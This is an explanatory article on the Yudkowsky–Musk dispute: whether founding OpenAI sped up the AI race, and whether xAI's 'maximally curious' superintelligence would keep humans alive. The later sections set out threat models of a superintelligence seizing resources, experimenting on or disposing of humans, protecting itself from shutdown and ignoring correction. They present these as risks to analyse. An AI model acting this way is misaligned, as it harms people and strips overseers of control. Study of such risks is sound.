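# Yudkowsky and Musk on the founding of OpenAI and xAI's "maximally curious" AI

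## Who Musk and Yudkowsky are, and what they have said to each other

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher who has argued for more than two decades that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone on Earth. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, helped start the AI companies OpenAI in 2015 and xAI in 2023. Musk shares much of Yudkowsky's fear, but they disagree about how Musk has acted on it. Yudkowsky believes that OpenAI made the danger worse, and that Musk's plan for xAI to build a "maximally curious" and "truth-seeking" AI would not protect anyone from a machine much smarter than people.

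### The two men

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has worked for most of its existence on how to make very capable AI safe. He also started LessWrong, the online forum where much of the early argument about AI risk took place. With Nate Soares, the institute's president, he wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title is its thesis. He has influenced people through argument, sometimes in ways he did not want. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has named Yudkowsky as his inspiration for getting into AI, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, noted in *AI #2* (2023).

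Musk invested in DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. That same year, he compared building AI to "summoning the demon". He and his co-founders set up OpenAI as a nonprofit that would share its research widely, partly so that Google would have a competitor. When he left the board, OpenAI said the reason was a possible conflict with Tesla's own AI work. He later started xAI but remained worried about AI. In October 2024, at an investment summit in Riyadh, he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10% to 20%. He was raising billions of dollars for xAI at the time, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) noted in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance that AI 'goes bad'*.

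| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2015 | Musk, Altman and others announce OpenAI |
| February 2018 | Musk leaves OpenAI's board |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT |
| February and March 2023 | Musk and Yudkowsky exchange posts on Twitter, which Musk owns and later renames X |
| July 2023 | Musk launches xAI, which goes on to build the Grok chatbots |
| September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares publish their book |
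| 2026 | xAI, now part of SpaceX, goes by the name SpaceXAI |

### Superintelligence, alignment and the AI race

A superintelligence is an AI much better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Yudkowsky likes to explain the idea with Stockfish, a chess program that no human can beat. You can predict that Stockfish will win but not which moves it will make, because if you could predict its moves, you would play as well as it does. A superintelligence's methods outside chess would also be hard to foresee, but it would probably achieve its goals. Much of this dispute is therefore about what those goals would be.

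Alignment means getting an AI to have the goals its makers intend. Yudkowsky thinks the difficulty starts well before writing down human morality, which newcomers often assume is the hard part. His example is asking an AI to make a second strawberry, identical to the first down to the cells, without destroying the world. Nobody has the technology to do this, so the AI would have to be clever enough to invent it. Yudkowsky claims that nobody knows how to build an AI that powerful and have it pursue even a task this mundane and nothing else. If he is right, the goal "understand the universe" has the same problem, since somebody still has to get the AI to pursue it.

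In an AI race, competition pushes each developer to build more capable AI sooner than it otherwise would, even if none of them means harm. Yudkowsky has compared AI to imaginary nuclear weapons that anyone can make out of laundry detergent. The bombs spit out gold, and bigger ones presumably spit out more, until somebody builds one so big that it sets fire to the atmosphere. Nobody can calculate what size that is, and the labs collecting the gold would rather not discuss it. In early 2023 he saw the beginnings of such a race between Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, and Google, neither of which wanted to lose to the other.

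### The posts of February and March 2023

The exchanges began with *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an interview that the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless released on February 20, 2023. It left the two hosts visibly shaken. Near the end, one of them asked Yudkowsky why he sounded more hopeless than he used to. Yudkowsky answered that he had let himself hope powerful people were at last taking notice when Musk attended a 2015 conference on the risk of an AI disaster. The result was OpenAI, which he called "fairly nearly the worst possible way of doing anything".

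Yudkowsky argued that OpenAI's founders had treated the danger as one of secret elites getting hold of AI, for which openness is a sensible remedy. He thought the danger was that nobody knew how to build AI safely. Any safe version would depend on deliberate limits to how hard the system works at its task, and anyone with a copy could remove them. He said that Musk, after warning about summoning demons, had set out to put a summoning circle in every household. He added that Musk chose openness because his friends were calling him a Luddite, but that is a guess about motive, and the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it. Yudkowsky had already made this complaint about OpenAI in a Twitter thread in 2021.

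Musk responded the next day with a question, which Yudkowsky answered directly. (The dates come from the numbers attached to posts on X, which encode the time of posting.) Thezvi called Musk's question "the right question", said good answers were hard to find, and urged the two men to meet because some of what Yudkowsky had to explain would not fit into a tweet. On February 22, an account that tracks whom technology executives follow reported that Musk had unfollowed Yudkowsky.

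On February 26 Musk posted that he was "having a bit of AI existential angst today". About two hours later Yudkowsky replied, "many things you could do to relieve your angst are actively counterproductive!" He warned Musk against the feeling that one must do something even if it makes matters worse, and told him to prove the prediction markets (sites where people bet on future events) wrong about him. Yudkowsky was alluding to the founding of OpenAI. By his account, Musk had founded it because he was frightened and felt that he must act.

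At around the same time, The Information, a technology news site, reported that Musk had approached researchers about building a rival to ChatGPT, which he considered "woke". One of them was Igor Babuschkin, who had recently left DeepMind and later co-founded xAI. Thezvi thought OpenAI had been a terrible idea and that a new lab would be another. He begged Musk in print not to start one, but expected it to do less harm than OpenAI had. In his view, OpenAI had already started a race between Google and Microsoft, so most of the damage was done, and a late entrant with less money might well change little.

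At Tesla's investor day on March 1, Musk called AI "quite dangerous technology", asked for a regulator to oversee it, and said, "I fear I may have done some things to accelerate it." He was not replying to Yudkowsky, but he conceded part of what Yudkowsky had been saying. He went further in an interview with *The Economist* in 2026.

The posts that followed in March have less substance. On March 5 Musk wrote, "In my case, I guess it would be the Luigi effect." This is a joke about the "Waluigi effect", the idea that training a chatbot to play a good character makes it easier to bring out the character's evil twin. Musk seems to mean that in his case the flip would be toward good. "In my case" sounds like a reply to someone, but the post contains no argument.

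Musk and Yudkowsky exchanged posts again on March 18. About thirteen hours later, on March 19, Musk wrote the post that matters most for what followed: "Maximum truth-seeking is my best guess for AI safety." The post does not mention Yudkowsky or any of his objections, and reads as a statement of Musk's own position. Musk wrote it nearly four months before xAI launched.

### From the pause letter to xAI

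That spring, Musk and Yudkowsky both wanted AI development to stop, at least for a while. Musk signed an open letter that called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky, who wanted a far more extensive halt, replied in *Time* magazine that the letter understated how serious the situation was, as the Latin Times reported, and that six months was not enough.

By July Musk had given up on stopping advanced AI. In discussions around xAI's launch, which the blogger Scott Alexander excerpted in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), Musk said he would pause it if he could, but that this did not seem realistic. He said he had been reluctant to enter the field at all. According to Fortune (2023), he also said xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI. xAI would aim to build a good AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that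 can learn any task a person can) that was "just trying to understand the universe".

Musk's case follows a familiar line of thought, that if the race will go on regardless, it is better to be in it with a safer design. Yudkowsky had answered a version of this argument in a question-and-answer session after the Bankless episode, before xAI existed. He said that if you hold back because you do not know how to make your AI safe, the others will storm ahead and kill everyone anyway, but at least you will not have done it yourself. He called this dying with more dignity. He did not promise that restraint by one developer would save anybody, so his objection to joining the race has to rest on either the harm that each new entrant adds or the wrongness of taking part in itself. Musk's case has a different gap, because joining helps only if the design really is safer.

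In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares responded to Musk's truth-seeking plan, and to a later post of his about retraining Grok on cleaned-up data, in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the online supplement to their book. They did not think cleaner data would fix the underlying trouble, or that training an AI for truth-seeking would make it care about truth. But they wrote that "the problem that distresses Elon Musk is real," meaning that AI companies protect their brands by making chatbots evasive about anything controversial.

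### The two claims in dispute

Yudkowsky's accusation about OpenAI combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that powerful AI arrived, or will arrive, sooner than it would have if nobody had founded OpenAI. The second is that OpenAI's founding lowered humanity's chance of survival. Yudkowsky's critics and admirers both infer the second from the first, but either could be true without the other.

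Even if OpenAI did speed up AI development, humanity's chances might be no worse if its people turned out to be more careful than whoever would have led the field in their place. An early scare might also help. Thezvi, who blamed OpenAI for starting a race, allowed that the recklessness on display might "wake people up a bit". OpenAI could also have done harm by spreading dangerous methods to more people, even if Google would have reached the same point on the same date. Yudkowsky considers openness separately from pace. When OpenAI stopped publishing everything and turned commercial, he called the change "an improvement, but not enough of one", although he thought the company was still charging ahead.

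Yudkowsky thinks speed matters to survival because alignment research needs time. He told Bankless that people could probably work out alignment given fifty years and unlimited retries, and that the question was whether they could finish before someone built the fatal system. If so, every year by which OpenAI sped up AI was a year lost to alignment research. But his pessimism also limits how much harm he can blame on OpenAI. He said in the same session that keeping AI closed and in the right hands "will also kill you" if nobody has solved alignment. On that view, OpenAI deprived humanity only of whatever chance it had of using the extra years well. If that chance was tiny, the loss was tiny too, however much sooner AI arrived.

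Musk says that an AI whose overriding goal is to understand the universe is "going to be pro-humanity", since people are more interesting than their absence. For xAI's plan to work, a superintelligence with this goal would have to keep humans alive, and the company would have to be able to train a superintelligence to have it. Yudkowsky rejects both claims, and the plan would fail if he were right about either.

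Musk uses "truth-seeking" to mean both telling users what is true, which is his concern when he complains about "woke" chatbots, and wanting to find out what is true, which his safety argument depends on. A chatbot could answer every question accurately without wanting to find out anything, so better answers from Grok would not by themselves show that xAI had built the curious AI that Musk's argument requires.

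## Whether founding OpenAI sped up the AI race

Yudkowsky made his accusation most harshly in October 2021, in a Twitter thread about how much credit billionaires deserve. He wrote that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He said Musk had wrecked a "nascent spirit of cooperation" by turning AI into a fight over which monkey gets the poison banana, and that nobody involved in the launch had done anything else of importance in their lives. When LessWrong readers discussed the thread in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, one assumed he was at least half joking, but another, who knew him as a great troll in person, thought he was simply describing what he believed.

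In the 2023 podcast interview, Yudkowsky said he learned from OpenAI's launch what humanity would choose to do about AI, and that he did his crying late at night and then went back to work. His despair is weak evidence of what the launch caused. The founders' emails are better evidence because they show what kind of lab Musk and Altman thought they were starting.

### Musk's and Altman's reasons

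*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the emails made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and the company's blog posts. On May 25, 2015, Altman told Musk he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" under Y Combinator, the startup investor he then ran. Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation.

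By late June Altman had a plan for a foundation to own the technology. Five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use it when the right use was unclear. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". Altman also had a letter on regulation, which he proposed holding back until the lab was under way. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

Musk had his own reasons to fear Google. Eva Roytburg reported in Fortune that Musk, testifying in Oakland in April 2026, accused Google co-founder Larry Page of loving robots as much as people and said Page had called him a "specieist" (someone who favors his own species). Musk's emails from 2016 are consistent with that story. In February of that year he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two months later he said that he and the others had created OpenAI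 so that no one company or person would control AI.

Yudkowsky complained that the founders worried about who would get AI when they should have worried that nobody could make it safe. The emails largely support his complaint. In his first message, Altman assumes AI is coming and goes straight to who should build it. The discussion of safety in the 2015 emails is mostly about who decides and what to release. For instance, a draft rule from November would have required the board's consent before the lab released anything that might endanger humanity. That was a real precaution, but it would have done nothing about a system that was already dangerous inside the lab.

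Musk lost the lawsuit in May 2026, the Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #73*. He had sued over OpenAI's turn from charity to business, so the verdict did not decide whether founding OpenAI had sped up AI.

### How one more lab could speed up the others

OpenAI behaved like a competitor from the start. Musk thought that announcing $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, so he asked for a figure of $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't provide. Two months after the launch, he wanted "a high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months. He guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% in two or three years, and added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. A lab that follows this rule will hurry even when its rivals don't. The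 emails don't show whether DeepMind sped up its research in response.

DeepMind did compete with OpenAI for staff. On the day of the launch, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI. The next day, OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each person to promise to ignore other offers. But other companies were already offering researchers high pay. One member of the team had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI lab, and a Google researcher OpenAI was trying to recruit already earned $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock. OpenAI attracted people mostly through its mission. Also, a researcher's move from Google to OpenAI doesn't by itself increase the total amount of AI research.

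In a 2023 essay excerpted in *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, Scott Alexander described the cooperation that Yudkowsky says Musk destroyed. Alexander wrote that in the early 2010s, the people working on alignment wanted above all to avoid a race. DeepMind was the first big AI company, so the plan was to let it go slowly, get everything right and avoid hype. Then Musk founded OpenAI and, in Alexander's words, "murdered that plan".

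The cooperation was a plan among people who worried about AI. Neither Alexander nor Yudkowsky points to any commitment from Google, DeepMind's owner, or from Facebook. One participant in the LessWrong discussion doubted that cooperation would have lasted the six years to 2021 even without OpenAI. Another noted that countries barely manage to cooperate on nuclear weapons, carbon emissions and vaccines, and thought AI would be harder because it costs less to build, gives a bigger advantage and changes faster. Yudkowsky called the cooperation "nascent", so he need not claim that a treaty was close. Still, he relied most on his claim about this cooperation, which has the least evidence of any in his thread.

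Alexander criticized the ideal of openness in "Should AI Be Open?", published six days after the launch. He worried about a hard takeoff, in which an AI goes very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He argued that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything helps the least careful developers, because careful ones lose the lead they would need to do the extra work. The blogger Ben Hoffman made a broader charge in a 2017 essay titled "OpenAI makes humanity less safe". He said the charge held if people could do something useful about the risk in the meantime.

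Musk heard the criticism as early as January 2, 2016, when someone whose name is redacted in the court record sent him Alexander's essay and warned that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and might increase the risk. Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that the lab should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

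Less than a month after the launch, Musk had agreed in private that the openness was temporary. Yudkowsky's picture of a summoning circle in every household is therefore unfair to what Musk intended, though it is fairer to the effect, because the public didn't see the email. They heard the many interviews in which, as Musk's correspondent had complained, Musk and his colleagues praised open-sourcing AI. One LessWrong commenter argued in 2021 that OpenAI had left behind a habit of booing anyone who kept research to themselves, and that labs would feel this pressure just when they most needed to be discreet. The same commenter blamed OpenAI for publicizing both the methods behind its GPT language models and the finding that such models improve predictably with size, which drew in new companies and investors.

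Another participant disagreed, arguing that openness can calm a race. A lab that knows how far along its rivals are, and that they will publish, can safely stop and think, much as inspections helped the United States and Russia reduce their nuclear arsenals. But labs can share their work only with each other, and publishing it to the world brings in new competitors.

Competing with Google also cost more than donors would give. In 2017 Musk demanded majority ownership of a for-profit OpenAI and the post of chief executive, according to a timeline that OpenAI published during the lawsuit. He got neither and left in February 2018. That December he told the company to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns. OpenAI chose the timeline's contents to embarrass an opponent, but the December message seems consistent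 with Musk's view three years earlier that $100 million was hopeless. Musk now condemns the commercial turn, but he had set up the lab to keep pace with Google and thought that this would take billions.

The evidence that OpenAI sped up the race is strongest for ChatGPT. Its release in November 2022 set off the contest between Microsoft and Google that Yudkowsky and thezvi were watching a few months later. It also reached people who had paid no attention to AI. A commenter on Akash's post of Alexander's essay called ChatGPT a "very compelling proof-of-concept to pour money into AI". The commenter added that Zhu Songchun, a professor at Peking University, had just told a Communist Party conference that China must go all in to beat the United States to AGI.

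OpenAI also produced competitors. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists Anthropic, which Dario and Daniela Amodei started in 2021 with several others who had left OpenAI. Sutskever later founded his own lab. Musk had founded OpenAI because he didn't trust Google with AI, and he launched xAI in 2023 partly because he disliked what OpenAI had become and no longer trusted it with AI. Hagy (2023) noted in *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing* that Musk and Altman both said they were building superintelligence to save humanity from extinction.

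### What Musk has conceded

In March 2023 Musk said only that he feared he "may have done some things" to accelerate AI. He was much more definite in *Elon Musk on AI*, an interview with *The Economist* released on July 23, 2026. He said he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which then had "more or less a monopoly on AI", and that Anthropic had since come out of OpenAI and now led the field. He said all this had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI", which "wasn't really my intention".

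With that statement, Musk concedes the first of Yudkowsky's two claims, that AI arrived sooner because of OpenAI. His concession doesn't prove the claim, because he knows no better than anyone else what would have happened without OpenAI. Saying that he accidentally sped up the most important technology of his age also implies that he mattered a great deal. But he had spent that spring in court presenting OpenAI's founding as a good deed that others betrayed, so the admission didn't obviously serve his interests.

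He did not concede that humanity's chances are worse as a result. In the same interview, he said he still saw some risk from AI and robots but had decided to look on the bright side. Even if there were a stop button, he said, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome is abundance for everyone. If he is right, speeding up AI may have benefited people.

Musk also said that "all roads lead to acceleration of AI", and that one could be sad about it or join the club. If he means that AI would have sped up to some degree whatever he did, this is consistent with his admission but excuses very little, because founding OpenAI could still have sped it up more. If he means that AI would have arrived just as soon without OpenAI, he contradicts that admission, but the remark has to mean something close to this to work as an excuse.

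Altman told Musk in 2015 that nobody could stop AI. At that time, by Musk's own account, one company dominated the field. At the trial in 2026, Musk said that AI was accelerating because "there is no agreement to limit AI" among several American companies and China, according to techyes' *Here we are in 2026 and ai is scary smart* (2026). An agreement would have needed fewer parties in 2015. The belief that nobody could stop AI helped persuade Altman and Musk to start another lab, and each new lab made AI harder to stop. Musk now wants the leading companies to hold a call every few weeks about safety and security, as Fortune reported in *Elon Musk says rival AI labs should peer review frontier models* (2026). Such calls would be a modest version of the cooperation Yudkowsky accuses him of wrecking.

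### Whether the race was coming anyway

If Musk had turned Altman down, Altman might have gone ahead without him, since in the surviving emails Altman proposes the lab and Musk agrees. The lab would probably have been weaker, because Musk pledged the money, offered to phone wavering recruits himself, and called hiring his "absolute top priority". Yudkowsky criticizes Musk in particular in his thread, but the case against OpenAI is stronger than the case that Musk alone made the difference.

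If nobody had founded OpenAI, Google would still have had most of the necessary technology. Its researchers published the transformer, the design underlying the GPT models, in 2017, and by 2022 Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, which it was holding back from general release. OpenAI's contribution was to bet early on making such models much bigger and then to release one to the public. Someone else would very likely have done both. Even the LessWrong commenter who made the fullest case against OpenAI granted that more labs would plausibly have appeared and the methods would have come out eventually, and claimed only that "OpenAI made it happen faster."

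It is hard to deny that OpenAI sped up the race at least somewhat. Google had a chatbot and a business reason to be careful with it, and hurried only after a competitor released one first. Nobody has measured how much sooner the race came as a result, and it could be several months or several years. The defense that "the race was coming anyway" would clear the company only if the race would have come just as soon without OpenAI, and those who offer the defense rarely argue for that.

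Musk's account of Page gives one reason to think a Google monopoly would have been worse than a faster race, and anyone who mainly fears that a few people will use AI to rule everybody else should take it seriously. Yudkowsky doesn't share that fear, since he expects a superintelligence that nobody has aligned to kill everyone, whoever owns it. If he is right, one slow lab is better than two fast ones, however unpleasant its owner. If alignment turns out to be manageable, the owner matters enormously and Musk's reason for founding OpenAI looks much better. The two men disagree here about how hard alignment is, and OpenAI's history can't settle that. Musk also still needs to show that OpenAI prevented a monopoly without doing unacceptable harm, and Yudkowsky still needs to show that Google would have gone slowly without rivals.

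OpenAI's defenders also point to the safety researchers it employed. Paul Christiano, whom Yudkowsky calls the main technical voice against his own view, worked on alignment there for years. Christiano, Dario Amodei and the researcher Chris Olah attended a 2015 dinner in Menlo Park about starting the lab, so Musk heard from people who knew the subject before going ahead. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, gave OpenAI $30 million and gained a board seat for its head, Holden Karnofsky. By the middle of 2021 Christiano, Amodei and Olah had all left. The reply on LessWrong was that such people could probably have found jobs at DeepMind, in which case their work doesn't count in OpenAI's favor. This seems mostly right, although a researcher may get more done at a lab whose founders sought out people worried about safety.

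A better defense is that OpenAI gave the world an early look at the danger. *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) judges the company a net benefit because its products were useful enough to attract attention and flawed enough to cause concern, which let the public discuss AI risk in concrete terms. One commenter on the post also found the new public attention reassuring, but said that any overall view of OpenAI had to include a judgment of its decision to work with Microsoft. In 2021, a LessWrong commenter had made the related point that DeepMind had far more resources, so if it had discovered the power of large language models first, it might have scaled them up much faster, leaving less time to see what was coming before it arrived.

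According to these arguments, OpenAI sped up AI but also gave people an earlier warning about it, so whether founding it was worthwhile depends on what people did with the warning. Yudkowsky expected them to waste it. In the 2023 interview, he pointed out that health agencies had learned little from a pandemic that killed a million Americans, and he doubted that anyone would learn more from a moderate AI disaster.

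### Yudkowsky's own part in it

Yudkowsky helped to start the race himself. TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023) recounts that in 2000, when few people took superintelligence seriously, he set up the institute that became MIRI. In 2010 he introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became one of the company's first investors. In February 2023 Altman posted that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind find funding and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman meant this as praise and suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve a Nobel Peace Prize for it, though Yudkowsky probably didn't welcome the compliment.

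Altman had reasons to enjoy saying this, and his ranking shouldn't be taken literally. But the influence was real, and it makes the 2021 thread awkward because Yudkowsky judged OpenAI's founders by their results and gave them no credit for good intentions. By that standard, he has to answer for an introduction that helped to fund the first lab in the race, and for two decades of warnings that persuaded some capable people to build what he was warning them about. The commenter on Akash's post drew the same conclusion about the whole movement: "the AI Safety community has created the AGI race."

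If anything, this supports Yudkowsky's view of OpenAI, because it is further evidence that one or two well-placed people could change how soon AI arrived. But it weakens his suggestion that Musk had an obviously better option. In 2015 Musk was frightened and had a great deal of money, but the people who had frightened him could not tell him what to spend it on. Yudkowsky could not say much more in 2023, when he told the podcast's listeners that he had no winning strategy and that his only advice was not to make things worse. He also said he expected the interview to do more harm than good.

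## Whether a maximally curious superintelligence would keep humans alive

Musk wants xAI to build a superintelligence whose overriding goal is to understand the universe. He told an interviewer in 2026 that this was the best goal he could think of for a great human future. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can give an AI this goal or any other, and he thinks the result would be lethal even if somebody did.

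### Musk's argument

Musk first made his case in July 2023, in two live audio talks on Twitter Spaces. On July 12, the day he launched xAI, he told two members of Congress why he preferred curiosity to programming morality into an AI. He said that somebody would have to choose whose morality to use, and that a programmed morality could turn into its opposite (NBC San Diego, *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China*). Two days later he said he expected curiosity to be safe because a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity" (quoted in Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*). He added that he is a huge fan of Mars, but that it is much less interesting than Earth with humans on it (Readwise transcript).

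He gave a longer version in February 2026 on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The AI wants above all to understand the universe.
2. Understanding takes intelligence and, Musk thinks, consciousness, so the AI will want more of both, and more kinds of both.
3. Humanity is part of the universe, and a curious AI will want to see where it goes.
4. Killing everyone would free up resources for only a few more robots, all alike, and would destroy the information that humanity holds.
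5. So the AI will keep humans alive and let them prosper.

Musk called these things probabilities and didn't promise that humans would be in charge. He expects AI to exceed the sum of all human intelligence in five or six years, and thinks it would be foolish to assume that anyone could control it after that. He wants humans to be "along for the ride". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, gave him credit for admitting this, but thought Musk no longer seemed very concerned about whether humans survive. Musk did say he was "very pro-human". He also said the spread of intelligence would be good in itself, and that it would "ideally" include human intelligence.

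The premise about intelligence and consciousness gives an AI little reason to keep humans alive. Musk expects more than 99% of all intelligence to be artificial eventually and, as Zvi noted, he expects the AI to be conscious too. If so, the AI could spread intelligence and consciousness across the galaxy without humans.

Musk also said, apparently as reassurance, that you can't understand the universe if you don't exist. But that would also give a curious AI a reason to protect itself, and people who could switch it off or build a rival would threaten its research. In a 2016 talk at Stanford, published as MIRI's *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky argued that AIs with very different goals would take similar first steps, just as a traveler takes a car to the airport whether the flight is to Toronto or Tokyo. Nearly any goal is easier for an AI to reach with more resources and harder to reach after somebody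 switches it off.

Musk's case therefore depends on humans being interesting enough to keep.

### More interesting than rocks

Patel asked Musk whether humans were really the most interesting collection of atoms. "But we're more interesting than rocks," Musk said. An AI that maximizes something chooses the best of all its options, so it would compare humans not just with rocks but with everything else it could make from the same matter and energy, including telescopes, computers and new kinds of minds. The comparison between Earth and Mars is also weak, because Earth would still be more interesting than Mars if it had forests and whales but no people.

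Patel told Musk that humans were not as interesting as what the AI could turn them into. Musk answered that many copies of the same robot would be dull. Zvi pointed out that an AI that cares about variety can make its robots different from each other. Patel similarly suggested that a million varieties of robot could spread to other star systems while humans stayed on Earth. Musk never explained why humans would add anything to such a collection.

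In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares object that happy, healthy, free humans are "not a particularly efficient use of resources" for pursuing and producing truths. This is hard to dispute as a claim about humans as researchers, and Musk doesn't dispute it.

But Musk wants the AI to keep humans as something to study, and humans can be worth studying even if they are inefficient researchers. The efficiency objection has to apply to humans as subjects of study too. It probably does, because an AI that studies people has no evident need for them to be happy or free, but showing this takes more argument than Yudkowsky and Soares give in the supplement.

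Zvi suspects that Musk is mistaken because he is used to treating goals as ways to move people in a useful direction. "Understand the universe" is a fine mission for a company, whose employees also have consciences and families and would refuse to dissect anyone for it. A superintelligence that cared about understanding above all else would have no comparable restraint.

### When the AI would spare some people

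Being a worse use of resources than the alternatives doesn't automatically doom humanity. Here is an illustrative calculation with invented numbers. Suppose the AI has 100 units of resources, spends *h* of them on humans and the other *e* on all its other research, and values the result at

ln(1 + *h*) + *b* · ln(1 + *e*)

where ln is the natural logarithm and *b* is how much more the AI values other research than it values humans at the same level of spending. The logarithms build in diminishing returns, so that each further unit spent on the same thing adds less than the one before.

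The AI does best when giving slightly more to humans would add as much value as giving slightly more to research. These add value at rates of 1/(1 + *h*) and *b*/(1 + *e*), respectively. Setting the rates equal, with *h* + *e* = 100, gives *h* = (101 − *b*)/(1 + *b*). If *b* is 50, humans keep 1 unit. If *b* is 101 or more, they keep nothing, because even with all 100 units going to research, a little more research would add at least as much value as the first resources given to humans.

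| *b* | Units for humans, out of 100 | Units for humans, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 908 |
| 50 | 1 | 195 |
| 101 | 0 | 97 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 9 |

So Musk has a point. An AI could value other research fifty times as highly as studying humans and still keep some people, because it would have done most of the other research worth doing before it needed the resources people use. The right-hand column also supports a common defense of Musk's view, that space holds plenty of other matter. Jupiter alone has more than 300 times the mass of Earth. Musk made a version of this argument, the best he gave Patel, when he said that eliminating humanity would yield very few extra robots.

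The reply works only if other research also has diminishing returns. In a large universe, there might always be something new to study, so every extra unit spent elsewhere would add the same amount, *c*. The AI would then spend 1/*c* − 1 units on humans, however much it owns, and nothing once *c* reaches 1. The AI would also start out on Earth, where the factories and power plants are, and might use up much of what people need before it could reach Jupiter.

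The formula also errs in humans' favor, because it assumes that nothing else can teach the AI what they teach. If simulated people could teach it the same things with half the resources, the AI would give them the whole human share, whatever the value of *b*. The variable *h* counts only the resources that the AI uses on humans, which could go toward keeping them in a nature reserve or in a row of tanks. One unit might not even be enough to sustain a population.

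### What a curious AI might do with people

Scott Alexander made this last point in Astral Codex Ten a few days after xAI's launch. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he wrote, but this rarely ends well for the fruit flies. An AI might find suffering more interesting than flourishing, or it might find both interesting and make half of humanity suffer as a control group.

A curious AI could also lose interest in humans. Alexander gave the example of scientists who built colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen. Once they knew, they went back to experiments such as measuring how long rats struggle before they drown. Humans would be permanently safe only if keeping them alive remained more interesting to the AI than anything else it could do with them, including replacing them with sentient lizard-people after a thousand years.

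Alexander doubted that leaving society intact was an efficient way to study humans. He predicted that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporize the originals, and run many rough simulations to learn the general principles of intelligent life. Some of the simulated people might be as crude as the citizens in the computer game SimCity, who have little more than traffic preferences. Then it would lose interest and take the Earth apart to build a giant particle accelerator. The scenario is partly a joke, and nobody could predict the steps in such detail. But each step follows from asking what would teach the AI the most, and Musk hasn't said where the reasoning fails.

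Shin thought of Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a supercomputer kills everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. The story illustrates how an AI could find humans fascinating and still treat them horribly, though as fiction it isn't evidence that one would.

Musk sometimes argues as though a love of truth would bring better values with it. Patel objected that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union were very good at discovering truths about nature, and that he wouldn't want communist scientists to become ever more powerful. Musk answered that people stuck in such a system will do their physics within it. This may excuse the physicists, but it doesn't answer Patel's objection, because their physics worked just as well whatever their governments did with it.

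Nobody could correct a maximally curious superintelligence if its goal led to harm. Alexander pointed out that Musk could order an obedient AI to try being maximally curious and tell it to stop if it began vivisecting people, but an AI with curiosity as its final goal would have no reason to listen. Alexander added that Musk, who doesn't want to dictate an AI's morality, would still be choosing its goal and couldn't change it later.

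### What "curiosity" could mean

Musk hasn't defined curiosity, and the outcome depends heavily on the definition. One possible meaning is wanting to have no unanswered questions. Musk said a curious AI would want to know where humanity will go, but Zvi noted that this question is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere. Alexander imagined an AI that wants to know the nature and position of every atom in the solar system, which it could do perfectly by emptying the solar system.

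Computer scientists usually define curiosity by how much an AI learns. In 2011 Laurent Orseau described "knowledge-seeking agents", idealized learners that value only learning about their environment. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of such agents, explains that they are appealing because knowledge is an objective quantity once the agent's hypotheses and their initial probabilities are fixed. Nobody has to decide which facts are worth knowing. This simplifies the mathematics, but it is dangerous for humans because the agent places no special value on knowing about them.

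*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes two kinds of knowledge-seeking agent. An entropy-seeking agent looks for observations it can't predict. An information-seeking agent looks for observations that help it learn which hypothesis about the world is true. Its information gain is how much an observation reduces its uncertainty, measured as entropy in bits.

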